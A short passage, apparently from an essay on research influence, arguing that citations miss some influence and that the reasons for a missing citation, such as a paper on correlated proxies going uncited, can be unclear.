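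Citations also miss some influence. A researcher may learn from a talk that a reward is identifiable only up to shaping and treat it as common knowledge, and a developer may drop a plan to infer goals from user behaviour without publishing the reason. The reason for a missing citation can also be unclear. Huang and colleagues may not have known about *Correlated Proxies*, or they may have read it and decided that a proxy with a permanent error was a different problem from their own.
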